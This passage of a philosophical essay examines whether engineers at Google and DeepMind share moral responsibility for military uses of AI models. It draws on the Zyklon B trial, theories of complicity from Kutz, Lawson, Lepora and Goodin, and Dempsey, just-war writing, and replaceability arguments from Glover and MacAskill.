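| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | The rule requires a sale |

Each of the three directors thinks a different condition fails, so all three would refuse the sale. But each condition passes by two votes to one, so the company's own rule commits it to selling. None of its directors supports that decision, and it is even harder to attribute to an engineer who wasn't at the meeting than to them.

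It doesn't follow that everyone is innocent. The directors could have noticed the result and changed the rule, and someone did deliver the tool. List and Pettit hold that a group's responsibility adds to that of the people who act for it and doesn't replace it. Skerker also rejects the idea that acting in a group is enough to clear everyone. If it were, a person could avoid blame for an assault by bringing an accomplice.

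### The Zyklon B trial

In March 1946, a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch and Stabenow, a firm that supplied Zyklon B, and had to decide how far down the company guilt extended. Zyklon B was a poison gas for killing lice and other vermin, but the SS, which ran the Nazi concentration camps, used it to murder people at Auschwitz and elsewhere. The prosecution charged the men with supplying the gas "well knowing" that it would be used for murder. According to the law report *The Zyklon B Case*, the prosecution alleged that deliveries to Auschwitz had reached nearly two tons a month by early 1944.

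Bruno Tesch owned the firm. His deputy, Karl Weinbacher, had full authority to run it while Tesch was travelling, which could be 200 days a year. Joachim Drosihn, the senior gassing technician, worked on scientific questions and inspected delousing chambers, including some in concentration camps. All three swore that they had not known about the gassing of prisoners.

The main evidence against Tesch came from his office staff. Emil Sehm, a bookkeeper, testified that in 1942 he had read a report in which Tesch advised military leaders on killing Jews with prussic acid, the active ingredient of Zyklon B, and offered to train SS men in the method. Sehm made a note of this but burned it the next day on a friend's advice. A stenographer testified that Tesch had told her about the gassing and had seemed as horrified as she was. Nobody gave such direct evidence against Weinbacher. The prosecution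 argued that, given how the firm worked, he must have known whatever Tesch knew.

Tesch's lawyer argued that supplying a material with legitimate uses was no war crime, a dual-use defence, as we would now call it. Weinbacher's lawyer said his client was only an employee, like Sehm and others who admitted some knowledge but were not being prosecuted. The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher, who were hanged in May, and acquitted Drosihn.

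An exhibition text from Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme (2017) attributes the acquittal to Drosihn's lack of influence over the firm's business. This is plausible, but the law report gives only the verdict, not the court's reasons. It does record the advice of the Judge Advocate, the lawyer who guided the officers trying the case. He advised them that, however much Drosihn knew, they could not find him guilty unless he had been in a position to influence or prevent the supply of gas to Auschwitz. The officers may have followed this advice, or they may have doubted that he knew.

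Weinbacher's conviction shows that the court did not accept employment as a defence for someone with authority over the sales. The court convicted both him and Tesch even though the gas had legitimate uses. This fits Skerker's view that people with more discretion bear more responsibility.

Drosihn's acquittal is a poorer guide to moral blame. The Judge Advocate asked about control over the outcome, whereas the control condition for moral responsibility concerns a person's own conduct. Drosihn may have been unable to stop the gas reaching Auschwitz but able to stop working for the firm that supplied it. The charge was also narrow. He had not sold any gas, and the court did not have to decide whether it was wrong to keep inspecting delousing chambers in camps where, as he testified, he had seen things "contrary to human dignity". A criminal court must also acquit when it has a reasonable doubt,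 but we can think less of someone on weaker evidence, and the consequences for that person are milder.

The hardest moral question in the case is whether Sehm and the stenographer did wrong, and the court never had to answer it. By their own accounts, they knew in 1942. They had no say over the sales, and they might have been killed for protesting. We might excuse their silence, or think they should at least have left the firm, but we can't settle the question by pointing out that nobody charged them.

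The crime in this case was mass murder, and nothing in the disputes at Google resembles it. But the way the court dealt with rank and knowledge inside a supplier is still relevant to them.

### Elected governments and unelected engineers

Leaving decisions to people higher up is easier to defend when voters can remove those people. Citizens elect a government, which decides how to defend the country and answers for it at the next election. If a few hundred unelected engineers could decide which tools the armed forces may have, they would be overruling millions of voters. Hassabis seems to have had a similar argument in mind at a DeepMind staff meeting in January 2026. According to TechSpot, he defended helping elected governments, for example with protection against cyberattacks and biological threats.

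Skerker offers a principle that could support the argument. Someone who takes part in a fair procedure, such as a vote in a decent organisation, has a duty to accept the result even if she loses. She expects the others to accept it when they lose, so she would be making an unfair exception for herself if she refused. Skerker is writing about decisions within organisations, but the reasoning extends naturally to elections. He allows that a decision may be so heinous that the duty no longer holds.

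The principle forbids subversion. An engineer who secretly weakened the army's software because she disliked its policy would be undoing a result she had no right to undo, but one who resigns leaves the policy in place and the government free to hire someone else. People can accept that the other side won an election without owing the winners their labour, and Skerker himself expects members to consider resigning when they learn that their organisation is acting unjustly.

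The objection is stronger against people who are very hard to replace. Turner wrote in Transformer that he thought Dean could have stopped Google's deal by threatening to leave. If Turner was right, one unelected scientist had something close to a veto over what Google sold. But Dean would not have had a veto over defence policy, because the Pentagon had other suppliers and Congress could pass a law if it thought the country needed a particular company's help.

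Voters also have less control over classified work than over most policies, since they can't punish a government for something they never hear about. Many of DeepMind's staff work in London, and neither they nor the foreigners whom American agencies watch choose the US government. For a British engineer, the argument would have to be that she should respect another country's democracy, which is reasonable but gives her no particular duty to work for its army.

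### Whether lawful means right

The 2026 agreement allows the Pentagon to use Gemini for any lawful purpose. Some lawful acts are wrong, so an employee cannot show that she does no wrong just by pointing out that she is helping only with what the law permits. The clearest examples come from war. Baker's first helicopter attacked the troops of a country that was the victim of aggression, and international law generally allows soldiers on both sides to kill one another, whichever side started the war. The philosopher Michael Walzer thinks this legal equality reflects a moral one. Jeff McMahan argues instead that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause generally do wrong even if they obey every rule about how to fight. If McMahan is right, an army can wrong nearly everyone it kills in a war without breaking the law.

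The law can also change while the act stays the same. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that a German court acquitted Peters, another supplier of Zyklon B. The judge explained that Peters could have been convicted as an accessory to attempted murder when he acted, and even during his earlier trials. But Germany had changed its penal code in 1953 and no longer punished participation in failed attempts to kill. That change did not reduce whatever blame Peters deserved.

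Where courts are independent and legislators debate in public, the legality of a practice is some evidence that other people have examined it and found it tolerable. A worker with little information of her own can reasonably give that evidence weight. Legality is weaker evidence when the government interprets the law in secret, or when the law was written before the technology existed.

### The moral case for defence work

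A worker who thinks her employer's customer is doing good doesn't need to argue that she is only an employee. Most people who aren't pacifists believe that a state may use force to protect its population from attack. If that is right, it is also permissible to make the equipment and software the state needs to do so. When the threat is grave and few people have the necessary skills, a worker who has them may even have a duty to help.

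Hassabis made this stronger claim after Google dropped its ban on weapons work. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), he said that Western democratic values were under threat and that Google was "duty bound" to help where it was uniquely able to. His examples were defences against cyberattacks and biological attacks that use AI. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, though he acknowledged that some countries were building them. According to Perrigo's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025), Hassabis regarded much of AI as a commodity by then, since anyone could download a fairly good model, but he thought DeepMind had "a moral duty" to help with "bespoke" work in cyber defence and biosecurity.

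This is a good argument for the work he describes. Few of the employees who protested would object to stopping a biological attack, and Turner's proposed contract would have allowed it. But the argument doesn't extend to the 2026 agreement, which also covers mission planning and weapons targeting. Google defended that deal by saying it was supplying its commercial models on standard terms. That sounds more like the commodity side of Hassabis's distinction, where he had claimed no special duty.

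Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska go much further in *The Technological Republic* (2025). Karp is the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to American and allied defence and intelligence agencies, and Zamiska is its head of corporate affairs. They argue that engineers once worked with the state on breakthroughs such as the atomic bomb and the internet, but that Silicon Valley has since wasted much of its talent on advertising, shopping and photo-sharing apps. In their view, its engineering elite has "an affirmative obligation to participate in the defense of the nation".

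Karp and Zamiska argue partly from the strength of America's rivals. *Palintir CEO talks morals* (2025), a review from the University of Technology Sydney, summarises their warning that China and Russia are recruiting their brightest people for national projects. They also appeal to gratitude, writing in *The Technological Republic, in brief* that Silicon Valley owes "a moral debt to the country that made its rise possible". Both men profit when governments buy more software, which is a reason to check their argument carefully, but not to dismiss it.

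The idea of a debt resembles the principle of fair play, which holds that people who benefit from a cooperative scheme should do their share to keep it going. Robert Nozick objected with the example of a neighbourhood that sets up a public entertainment system, with each resident running it for a day. He thought that if you had enjoyed listening from your window but never asked for the system, you would not have to give up a day when your turn came. George Klosko replied that some benefits, including national defence, are so important that we can assume everyone wants them, and that these can create obligations even for people who never asked for them.

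Suppose Klosko is right. Engineers, like other citizens, already pay taxes that fund the armed forces, so Karp and Zamiska would have to explain why engineers owe their working lives as well. The most likely answer is that engineers have rare skills, but that would also be a reason for them to work on other things the country needs. Karp and Zamiska themselves complain in their book that medicine and space travel are neglected. A researcher who left an advertising team to work on vaccines would have repaid some of the debt. And no debt to a country could oblige someone to help it do wrong, so we would still have to know whether a particular contract was acceptable.

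Karp and Zamiska criticise Silicon Valley's founders because "few asked what needed to be built, and why". That criticism hardly applies to the employees who protested against Maven, who asked this question about drone software but reached a different answer from Karp and Zamiska.

Another argument is that better software can make war less terrible. Google said that Maven was meant to save lives. An analyst tired from hours of watching drone footage may mistake a farmer's shovel for a rifle, and a program that labels objects more reliably might prevent an attack on the farmer. An engineer who refuses to build it then has to consider the people the existing, worse methods will kill.

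Whether precision spares civilians depends on how the military uses it. Suppose an air force carries out 100 strikes a year and hits the wrong people in ten of them. New software halves the error rate to 5 per cent, but it also finds targets so much faster that the air force now carries out 300 strikes a year and hits the wrong people in 15 of them. The extra strikes might be justified if they shortened the war. But accuracy in tests doesn't show that the engineer's work spares civilians, and the figures she would need are usually the customer's secrets. Precision also doesn't protect people whom the military has decided to attack for bad reasons.

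### Uses that the supplier cannot choose

Philosophers of war separate the justice of going to war from the justice of how an army fights, because a country that is rightly defending itself can still bomb a hospital. Its cause would justify making radar to detect incoming aircraft, but not bombing the hospital. A supplier who hands over a general tool, with no power to refuse particular uses, may be helping with both the defense and the bombing.

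Supplying something you can't control is sometimes permissible. A company that sells trucks to a decent army can expect that a soldier will one day misuse one. Most of us would not blame the company, since misuse is rare, the army punishes it and the trucks are needed. Whether a supplier is justified depends on how common and how serious she can reasonably expect the bad uses to be, and on whether she could have ruled out the worst of them.

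Turner's draft shows that somebody at Google had thought about how to rule them out. The Pentagon might have refused his terms, but Google's executives decided to sign without binding limits, and an engineer can fairly complain if we blame her as much as them. She still has to decide what to expect from the customer. She knows fairly well what she is helping with if she builds a system that can only intercept missiles, but if she improves a general model, she has to rely on her opinion of the people in charge, who may be replaced several times during the contract.

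## The case that knowing participants share responsibility

Suppose the people in charge use the software for something wrong, such as bombing a hospital. Several theories of complicity imply that some of the supplier's engineers share responsibility for the deaths, even if they gave no orders and knew nothing about the target. Depending on the theory, an engineer is responsible because she intended to take part in a joint project, knew where her work would go, gave practical help, or shared her colleagues' values. All of these theories require that someone else did something wrong, so she would not be complicit if the sale and the strike were both justified.

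### Kutz: taking part on purpose

In February 1945, British and American bombers set off a firestorm in Dresden that killed tens of thousands of people, most of them civilians. About 8,000 airmen took part, and each plane added so little to the fire that the city would have burned without it. So each airman could truthfully say he had made no difference. If that cleared him, it would clear all the others too, and none of the people who burned the city down would be responsible.

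The philosopher Christopher Kutz, in *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of his book *Complicity* (2000), argues that an airman becomes accountable by intentionally taking part. His argument rests on a modest account of acting together, which requires only that each person intends to do their part towards a goal and that their ideas of the goal overlap enough. They don't have to respond to one another's moves, as two people do on a walk. If one friend buys cheese for a picnic and another buys wine, they are both authors of the picnic, though each made only one of the purchases. On Kutz's view, everyone who intentionally takes part in a wrong is likewise accountable for what the group does, "independently of the actual difference I make".

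Lawson (2013) explains in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing* that Kutz deliberately set the requirement low so that people could not excuse themselves by saying they were just doing their jobs, and crime syndicates could not protect their members by giving each one a small, separate task.

Being accountable for Dresden doesn't mean deserving as much blame as someone who burned down a city alone. According to the online commentary *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, the airmen owe things like regret, memory and self-scrutiny, and perhaps active support for peace with Germany after the war. An airman who said he didn't care what happened because he had no effect on the number of dead would be morally at fault. Similarly, an engineer who learned that an air force had used her model to bomb a hospital would owe more than saying she wrote only a small part of the code.

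Kutz also discusses a company that sells land mines. Its vice-president for sales has to promote them, perhaps by stressing how destructive or reliable they are, so she can't do her job without making their use her concern. A mid-level engineer is harder to judge. He means to do his part in producing control modules, but perhaps not in supplying other people's wars. Kutz still counts him as a participant, but a less accountable one than the vice-president.

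A company that sells a general AI model can claim that air strikes are no part of its plan, which a company that sells land mines can hardly say of explosions, because a mine has only one use. The AI company's staff make and sell the model together, but the air force plans and carries out the strikes. Kutz's principle is about wrongs that "we" do, so it easily covers a wrongful sale, but it covers the bombing only if the engineer also means to help the air force with it. Lawford-Smith, in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, argues similarly that shoppers who buy clothes from sweatshops do not join in exploiting the workers, because the manufacturers do that.

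Lawford-Smith also thinks the principle makes people accountable for too much. In her example, Manu hears that his workmates want to play rugby in a park, so he drives off some picnickers there by kicking their plates and spitting in their salad, as his contribution to the game. Kutz writes as if each participant's will is present in whatever the others do for the shared goal, so the workmates would have to answer for the spitting, which they knew nothing about. An engineer would likewise have to answer for a bribe that a salesman paid to win the contract. We can avoid this by holding each person accountable for the group's act but not for every method another member used. The engineer would still share responsibility for a wrongful sale.

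### Lawson: knowing is enough

Lawson agrees that a participant need not make a difference, but drops the requirement of a shared goal. The main example is climate change. Motorists together do serious damage, but nobody drives in order to warm the planet, so Kutz doesn't count them as participants in a collective act. Lawson thinks they still wrong the victims together. On this version of the principle, a person is accountable for a collective harm if she knowingly contributes to it, even if nobody in the group intends it.

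Under Lawson's principle, an engineer who knows that her model is helping the air force to attack people wrongly shares responsibility for the result, even if her company only sold the model and she didn't want anyone bombed. Lawson considers including people who ought to know about the harm, but leaves them out because it is hard to say how much we must all find out about the distant effects of what we do. The principle therefore doesn't cover an engineer who carefully avoids asking about the customer.

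The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected to Kutz that, on a strong reading, his view would let us blame any one airman for the destruction of Dresden. Lawson admits that the broader version is even more vulnerable to this objection, and replies that people can share responsibility for the same harm to different degrees. The degree depends first on the kind of job, and only then on how much each person got done. At the mine company, the vice-president is more to blame than the shipping clerk, even if the clerk works twelve-hour shifts and she comes in only now and then to make a decision, because she can't succeed without treating the sale of mines as something worth achieving. The engineer has to do this to some extent, since he must make sure the mines work, but the clerk has to do it much less.

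This ranking works less well for general AI. A researcher who improves a model's reasoning never has to think about targets, even if her improvement helps the air force more than anything its account manager does. Lawson's method puts more blame on the account manager, because his job is to help the air force get what it wants from the product. That seems right if the researcher could hardly have foreseen this use, but less so if she has read the contract.

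### Lepora and Goodin: helping with someone else's wrong

Chiara Lepora, who has worked for the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of practical help in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). Their interest in the subject comes partly from humanitarian work, where an agency may have to supply a warlord to reach starving people. Their short summary of the book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), defines complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. The helper doesn't have to join in the wrong or share the wrongdoer's aims, but she must act voluntarily and either know that she may be helping with something wrong or be in a position where she could and should know. Unlike Lawson, they don't excuse an engineer who deliberately avoids finding out.

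Some people are more than complicit on this definition, and others less. The online commentary *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives examples from technology. Consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive government can track innocent people are co-principals, meaning they commit the wrong along with the government. A researcher who develops a better face recognition algorithm only contributes to the harm that others do with it. People who merely keep company with wrongdoers, or overlook or forgive what they do, aren't complicit unless this contributes to the wrong.

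A contribution can count even if the wrong would have happened without it. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, imagines a measure that needs three votes and gets four. It would have passed if any one of the four had not voted for it, but each of them helped to pass it. Lepora and Goodin call a contribution "potentially essential" if it would have been necessary if events had gone a little differently. For example, a back-up assassin would have been necessary if the first one had missed.

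They grade blame by four things: how bad the wrong is, how responsible the helper is for helping, how much she contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purposes. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* prints their formula as:

`CB = (RF*BF*CF) + (RF*SP)`

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| CB | Complicit blameworthiness: how much the helper is to blame, leaving aside any greater good that her act served |
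| RF | Responsibility factor, which depends on V, Kc and Kw |
| V | Voluntariness: whether she acted freely |
| Kc | Knowledge of contribution: whether she knew, or could and should have known, that she might be helping |
| Kw | Knowledge of wrongness: whether she knew, or could and should have known, that the thing she was helping with was wrong |
| BF | Badness factor: how bad the main wrong is |
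| CF | Contribution factor, which depends on C, Prox, Rvse, Temp, Pr and Resp |
| C | Centrality: how large and how essential her contribution was |
| Prox | Proximity: how close it came to the wrong in the chain of causes |
| Rvse | Reversibility: whether she or anyone else could undo it |
| Temp | Temporality: its timing, and whether she did it once or repeatedly |
| Pr | Planning role: whether she made the plan or followed it |
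| Resp | Responsiveness: how far she and the wrongdoer responded to each other |
| SP | Shared purpose: how far her aims overlapped with the wrongdoer's, how strongly she held them, and how much they guided her |

If any of V, Kc or Kw is zero, RF is zero, and the helper is not to blame. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint helps the robbers but is not to blame. A helper can also be more to blame than the person who does the worse thing. In one of Lepora and Goodin's examples, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots another woman, and Jim does. Killing is worse than inducing someone to kill, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acted under duress and Sam did not. By the same reasoning, an executive who knew what a customer was planning could be more to blame for a bombing than a pilot whose commanders had lied to him.

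An engineer who hates the contract scores zero for shared purpose (SP), but the first half of the formula still applies to her. By this standard, Skerker's reluctant mechanic is to blame for repairing the helicopter, but less so than a colleague who approves of the bombing.

In an invented example, every factor runs from 0 to 1, and the wrong is as bad as possible, so BF is 1. An engineer who adapts a model for choosing targets, and dislikes doing it, might have an RF of 0.8 and a CF of 0.5, which makes her blame 0.4. A technician who maintains the servers has the same RF but a CF of only 0.05, so his blame is 0.04. If he is delighted by the bombing, with an SP of 0.5, his blame rises to 0.44, which is more than the engineer's.

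That is hard to accept. It follows because the second half of the formula leaves out contribution and badness, so an enthusiast gets the same extra blame no matter how little he helps or what he helps with. Giving SP a smaller scale would avoid this result, but then someone has to choose the scale. The formula is more useful as a list of questions to ask about a job than as a way to calculate blame.

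### Complicity through a shared culture

An employee might contribute to a colleague's wrongdoing without working on that colleague's project. Dempsey (2015), in *Moral Responsibility, Shared Values, and Corporate Culture*, defines a corporate culture as the intrinsic values that members of an organisation share and that underpin its goals. By sharing a value, members give one another reasons to act on it. If the value predictably encourages some of them to do wrong, everyone who took part in the culture has contributed to that wrong and bears some responsibility. In a sales office where everybody admires whoever closes the biggest deal, the people who applauded earlier deals would be a little to blame if a colleague lied to a customer to close another.

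To apply this to Google, we would have to name the value. A habit of keeping quiet about contracts and trusting management is a better candidate than enthusiasm for military contracts, since thousands of employees have signed letters against them. If colleagues in teams like Liguori's encouraged one another to keep quiet, and their silence made it easier for executives to sign, Dempsey's account would make them partly responsible. Liguori did the opposite by continuing to raise the subject. But the account concerns wrongs that members of the organisation commit, so it applies more easily to the executives' decision to sell than to anything the Israeli or American military later did.

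Collins and de Haan argue in *Interconnected Blameworthiness* that shared intentions, influence on one another and common knowledge all make a member of a group blameworthy for more of what other people do. Common knowledge means everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. The open letters and news reports of 2026 gave Google's staff a good deal of common knowledge. Collins and de Haan treat the degree of a person's blame separately, and think it is mostly under her own control.

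### Where the verdicts part

Suppose an air force is wrongly bombing villages using a company's drone software and cloud services. These theories seem to support the following verdicts on whether each of four employees is complicit, though none was written for exactly this case.

| | Kutz | Lawson | Lepora and Goodin | Dempsey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who trains the drone model | Yes, if she means to help the air force attack | Yes, if she knows that she is helping | Yes, with a large contribution, if she could and should know | Only if she shares the values behind the sale |
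| Technician on general cloud servers | Probably not | Yes, once he knows | Yes, but only slightly | Only if he shares those values |
| Weather researcher | No | Not unless her work helps the air force | Not unless her work or reputation helps | Yes, if she shares those values |
| Executive who signs the contract | Yes, at least in the sale | Yes, if he knows about the bombing | Yes, and probably the most | Yes, and he shapes the values |

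The technician's case shows the difference between intention and knowledge most clearly. He means to keep the servers running for everybody, so he doesn't share the air force's goal. But for Lawson, reading one newspaper article about the bombing could make him complicit, even though his work stays the same. This seems less strange when compared with a pharmacist who learns that a regular customer is poisoning his own wife and keeps serving him, since the pharmacist's work hasn't changed either.

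The weather researcher's position is much like Liguori's on her power-grid project. Lepora and Goodin would ask whether such work helped the contract. If the company's reputation for good works made it easier to win the contract or keep critics quiet, the researcher contributed to the contract. If it had no such effect, she was only close to the wrongdoers, which may reflect badly on her without making her complicit. Under Kutz's principle she would not be complicit, and probably neither would Mayrhofer, because he worked on Android security. He could still dislike being part of the company, which is a good enough reason to leave.

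The engineer can be judged more harshly if she works closely with the customer. The 2026 agreement can require adjustments to a model's safety filters. If she made them for a unit that she knew was choosing targets unlawfully, her role would be much like that of the consultants who installed the biometric database, who were co-principals.

The theories mostly agree that the executive is complicit, so his best defence may be that his complicity was permissible. In *Institutionally Driven Moral Conflicts and Managerial Action*, Monge (2014) considers this defence in an earlier case at Google. In 2006, the company launched a search engine in China that removed results the government might object to. It told users when it removed results, and it kept Gmail and its blogging service out of the country to avoid having to hand over personal data. Monge argues that managers may contribute to someone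 else's wrong only if they aim and act to minimise the company's part in it. This usually includes trying to change the conditions that produce the wrong. They must also tell the people connected with the company that they take the interests at stake seriously.

Google's executives would have trouble meeting either condition in 2026, since they signed without binding limits and didn't tell their own staff.

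### Guns, food and general-purpose software

Philosophers of war have long argued about a similar group, the workers who supply armies. Walzer thinks an army may attack people who make the enemy's weapons but not people who grow its food, because soldiers need food as human beings, in peacetime as well as in war. First Things' *Fruit Trees* quotes him extending this to infrastructure. He argues that a bridge that carries supplies to an army is a fair target, but that power and water "are very much like food", since everyone else needs them just as much.

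In *Guns, Food, and Liability to Attack in War*, Fabre (2009) lists food, shelter, protective clothing and medical care alongside weapons and transport as things an army could not fight without. So if farmers and gunsmiths differ in moral responsibility, it can't be because armies need farmers less.

McMahan's view makes the problem worse. He thinks that people lose their protection from attack by being responsible for an unjust threat, whether or not they wear a uniform, and civilians can contribute to an unjust war in many ways. Beebee and Kaiserman report in *Causal Contribution in War* that McMahan, Fabre and others argue that most civilians still may not be attacked, because their contributions are usually too small or remote. But it takes much less to deserve some blame than to lose protection from being killed, so a farmer whom no army may attack could still be slightly at fault for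 feeding soldiers who are fighting an unjust war.

General cloud services look more like food, power or water, since armies use the same services as hospitals to store files and send emails. The comparison weakens once a supplier starts building specifically for the military, for example by making a system for sorting intercepted phone calls, which a hospital would have no use for.

General AI models are harder to classify. They resemble food in that everyone gets the same product, which is roughly what Google meant by saying that it supplied commercial models on standard terms. But food only keeps a soldier fit to fight, while a model that plans missions or selects targets does part of the fighting. A soldier needs a list of targets only in order to fight, so by Walzer's test a model in a targeting system is closer to a gun, even if an identical copy is translating documents somewhere else.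 The people who train the model are a bit like steelworkers whose steel goes into both tractors and shells, while someone who adapts it for targeting is like a worker who makes the shells.

### How far complicity spreads

Critics of these theories can point out that engineers aren't the only people who help. A cook in Google's cafeteria feeds the engineers. Shareholders provide capital, customers who buy extra photo storage help pay for data centres, and American taxpayers fund the Pentagon. Any of them may have read about the contract. If they are all complicit, complicity seems to be an ordinary part of modern life, and it is hard to see why it should trouble an engineer.

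Kutz accepts some of this, and in his book he argues against limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested when a company has to pay for harm it caused. Other defenders reply that most of these people are complicit only to a tiny degree. Lawson thinks the mine company's clerk is almost certainly justified in staying if he has a family to support and few other jobs open to him, because so remote a contribution doesn't need a strong justification. Katz thinks someone who buys a dress from a huge retailer contributes to the slavery behind it, but so slightly that complicity alone won't usually show that buying it was wrong all things considered. Lawford-Smith is stricter with shoppers because, although a single purchase is seldom central to the wrong, people buy things repeatedly and usually can't undo the effects, so their contributions add up.

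We then need a way to measure the degree, and causal contribution doesn't help much. Beebee and Kaiserman ask whether an army medic contributes more to the threat a soldier poses than the factory mechanic who helped to make her ammunition. They find that this depends heavily on details outside either person's work, such as whether there was a back-up. The same job can make a large contribution in one war and a small one in another, so the size of the contribution doesn't neatly separate kinds of worker. Carolina Sartorio doubts that causation comes in degrees at all, in an article she discusses in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees* (2020) on the philosophy blog Justice Everywhere. If Sartorio is right, we can't call the cook less complicit on the grounds that she causes less of the harm.

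Proximity is a more useful test. The cook's lunches affect a bombing only through the decisions of many other people, while the engineer who adapts the targeting system is much closer to it. But distance can be misleading with software, because a researcher who finished her work years before a strike may have designed the part of the model that picks out the target.

Some of the other cases differ in voluntariness and purpose. Taxpayers face prosecution if they don't pay, so their contribution is barely voluntary. A customer who wants somewhere to keep her photographs isn't trying to help the Pentagon. A shareholder who buys shares hoping for more military contracts shares part of the executives' purpose, and it seems fair to call him complicit. That is much less true of someone whose pension fund happens to own the shares.

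A better way to tell the cook from the engineer is to ask what each would do if the company had no military customers. The cook would make the same lunch and the technician would maintain much the same servers, but the engineer who adapts models for targeting would have a different job. This is close to Lawson's idea that some jobs commit people to the harmful outcome more than others. By this test, engineers who train general models fall somewhere in the middle, because they would do nearly the same work without the Pentagon, but they also make the product it bought.

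Even a small share of the blame may matter if the wrong is terrible, as with one per cent of the responsibility for a hundred deaths. But Lepora and Goodin don't think a complicit person must always stop. If an aid agency supplies a warlord because people would otherwise starve, Lepora and Goodin would still call its help to him an evil, but the agency may be doing the best it can. An engineer could defend staying in the same way if her work did enough good, but she would have to weigh that good against what the customer does with her work.

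## The case that only the difference a worker makes counts

Replaceability is the claim that someone else would do the same job if a worker declined it. If an engineer's employer would replace her, the same people will be bombed whether she stays or quits, so she might leave the bombing out when she weighs the good she does against what the customer does with her work. Counting the bombing assumes that the customer would do less of it without her.

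Tony Blair in 2002 and Boris Johnson in 2016 both used the same argument about arms exports, according to *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024). They argued that if they shut down Britain's arms trade, someone else would supply the weapons.

The argument appeals most to consequentialists, who judge an act right or wrong only by comparing its outcome with the outcomes of the person's alternatives. A strict consequentialist thinks an engineer's work can't be wrong if it really makes no difference. Kutz and Lawson, by contrast, think someone can share responsibility for a wrong without making any difference to it.

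### Small differences and none at all

In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975; Polish translation *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*), the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagines a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but points out, correctly, that if he turns the job down, somebody else will take it. Glover observes that people could defend almost any evil this way, since there will always be someone willing to work as a hired killer or a police torturer. Most of us wouldn't take this defence seriously from a torturer, yet Glover thinks it is very hard to refute, especially for people who judge acts by their consequences.

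He deals first with a weaker excuse, that one person's part is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one villager's bowl of beans. A week later they come back with moral doubts, and each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit says he has harmed no one, but the villagers go just as hungry as before.

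Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each person has caused a fraction of it, even if nobody could detect that fraction alone. He calls this the principle of divisibility. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College lecture notes on Glover's paper, points out that each bandit's fraction comes to a hundred beans, or one villager's lunch. If a thousand improvements, each too small for any pilot to notice, add up to a targeting model that kills people, an engineer who makes one of them is in the same position as a bandit who takes one bean from each bowl.

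The principle doesn't apply where there is a sharp cut-off. If a candidate wins an election by 1,000 votes, one supporter more or less doesn't change who wins. Similarly, suppose the air force will buy any model that scores at least 95 per cent in a test, and the company's model would have scored 97 per cent without the engineer. Then she didn't help the company win the contract, although she may have affected how well the model works afterwards.

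None of this answers the weapons scientist's argument. His contribution may be large and easy to see, and he claims only that another scientist would have made it.

### Sophie and her replacement

William MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, uses the argument to compare careers. In his example, Sophie could save ten lives a week by working for a charity. If she doesn't take the job, the charity will hire the next best applicant, who might save nine. Sophie's taking the job would then save only one more life a week.

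The same subtraction applies to harm. MacAskill imagines Sophie working as an engineer for a petrochemical company and giving most of her pay to charity. Someone else would have taken the job and probably caused at least as much pollution, so nobody is worse off because she took it, and the people her donations help are better off. He thinks an altruist can often do more good this way than in a lower-paid job that nobody objects to. He includes work in the arms industry, but not careers such as hit man or concentration camp guard. He is ranking careers by how much they help others, not saying what anyone is obliged to do.

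Few engineers could use this whole argument, because part of it depends on Sophie giving away two-thirds of a large salary. An engineer who keeps her salary can say only that she does no more harm than her replacement would.

Pollution is also an unusually favourable example, because carbon dioxide from any source affects everyone a little. Two engineers, however, would probably build slightly different targeting systems, which would lead to attacks on different people. Some victims would then be worse off because one engineer took the job instead of the other, even if the number of deaths stayed the same. MacAskill accepts that taking a job can make some people worse off in this way. He argues that it can still be the better choice if the harm is an unintended side effect and the worker either reduces the total harm or does enough good to outweigh it. The death of a bystander from a missed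 shot may be a side effect, but a targeting system is built to kill the people it selects.

MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who deliberately mismanaged the munitions factories he ran for the Nazis and spent the proceeds on saving 1,200 Jews. His case shows that working for an immoral organisation can be right. But Schindler made an enormous difference, so the example doesn't help someone whose only defence is that she makes no difference.

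### How much of the work a replacement does

Whether someone else would do the same job is a factual question, and the answer is seldom a plain yes. Suppose an employer offers an engineer two years' work on a targeting system, and that her work would lead to 50 wrongful strikes (the numbers here are invented). If she declines, there is a 20 per cent chance that the post stays empty throughout. Otherwise, after six months the company hires someone 90 per cent as good at the job, who works the remaining 18 months. For simplicity, assume that the number of strikes rises in proportion to the work done.

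The replacement then accounts for an expected 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9 × 50 = 27 wrongful strikes, so the engineer prevents an expected 23 by declining. The table adds two cases in which the company can replace her much more easily.

| Chance the company fills the post | Delay | Replacement's output compared with hers | Expected wrongful strikes if she declines | Difference she makes by declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
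| 80% | 6 months | 90% | 27 | 23 fewer |
| 98% | 1 month | 98% | 46 | 4 fewer |
| 98% | 1 month | 120% | 56 | 6 more |

In the second case she is about as replaceable as a skilled worker could be, but declining still prevents four wrongful strikes. It would be a mistake to dismiss those four because 46 others will happen anyway. Glover makes the same point about people who feel that saving one life in a famine is pointless because so many others will die.

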